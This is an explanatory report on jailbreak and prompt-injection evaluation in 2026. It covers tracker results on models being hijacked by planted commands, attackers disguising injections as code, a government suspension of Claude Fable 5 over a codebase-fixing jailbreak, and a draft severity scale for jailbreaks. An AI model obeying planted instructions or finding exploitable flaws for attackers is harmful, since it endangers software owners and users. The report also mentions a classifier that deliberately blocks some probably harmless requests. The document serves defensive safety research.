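The companies have replaced several of these models since July. The newest comparison is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the safety company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures resistance to commands planted in outside material. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on it, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers took control of them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, but attackers took control of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time.

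Allowing 15 attacks raises these numbers considerably. If the attacks were independent, 94.3% within 15 would correspond to about 17% for each attack, and 2.3% to less than 0.2%. The gap between the models is very large either way. Google's good result can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor one in July, because the July test measured jailbreaks and used an older model.

Zico Kolter, who helped develop GCG and is now Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that attackers are using long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions. This applies the code disguise to prompt injection, although the tracker's overall rates don't show how much of the success comes from it. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI companies. It says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what they report, and the bad result for Nvidia, its partner on 12 of the benchmarks, is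 some evidence for this claim.

In OpenAI's own tests, newer models resisted known attacks better. When a command was planted in search results or in another program's output, GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 for resistance, GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government cited national security in an export control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by turning both models off for every customer. Much of what is public about the reasons for the order comes from an interested party, Anthropic, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

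According to the statement, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it, a request programmers make every day. The user stated the task openly, without the disguise used in CodeAttack or the hidden command of a prompt injection.

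But an attacker can make the same request. To fix a flaw, the model first has to find it, and someone who doesn't own the software could use that information to break in. If Fable 5 could find serious flaws that other models missed, an ordinary request would be enough to make it dangerous, and the government would have reasonable grounds for concern. It isn't clear from Anthropic's description of the directive whether officials reasoned this way.

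Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. It argued that companies could hardly release new models if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also describes the jailbreak as narrow and alleged.

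Anthropic later restored Fable 5 worldwide and published a list of what its cyber classifiers should block. Anthropic classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign. It classes finding flaws that other widely available models can't find as high-risk, and wants to block it. A request to fix a codebase could fall into either category, depending on what is wrong with the code, and a classifier that reads only the request can't distinguish the two. Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and says it set this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

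### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

The dispute was partly about severity, and the industry had no agreed way to measure it. In July, Anthropic proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, followed in November with a draft for use across companies. Kumari's *Explained* describes the draft as a common method for judging attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

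The draft rates a jailbreak on four scales, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* explains what the two ends of each scale mean.

| What the score measures | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | As capable as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works on two or more unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
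| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two scores measure how likely someone is to use the jailbreak. The four scores together produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

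The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably score high on capability gain, because they left the model's abilities intact, but lower on ease of discovery, because the testers had privileged access. FAR.AI's attacks on Grok would score high on ease of discovery, but their capability gain is unknown because nobody measured whether the answers were correct, or better than what an attacker could get elsewhere.

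For the Fable 5 technique, deployment and discovery would both score high, because anyone can ask a model to fix code. The rating would then depend almost entirely on capability gain. On Anthropic's account this is 0, but it could be as high as 3 if the same request also uncovered serious flaws that no other model could find.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's proposal, which uses nearly the same four measures, gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before that date would have been severe. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, because any security scanner can detect the flaw.

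Comparing a jailbreak with what is already available is a sensible way to estimate the added harm, but it can hide failures when safeguards are as uneven as FAR.AI found. If anyone with $24 and the right software can get help with cyberattacks from one company's model, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores low because it adds little. That low score could give the better-protected model's developer less reason to repair its safeguards, even though they failed.
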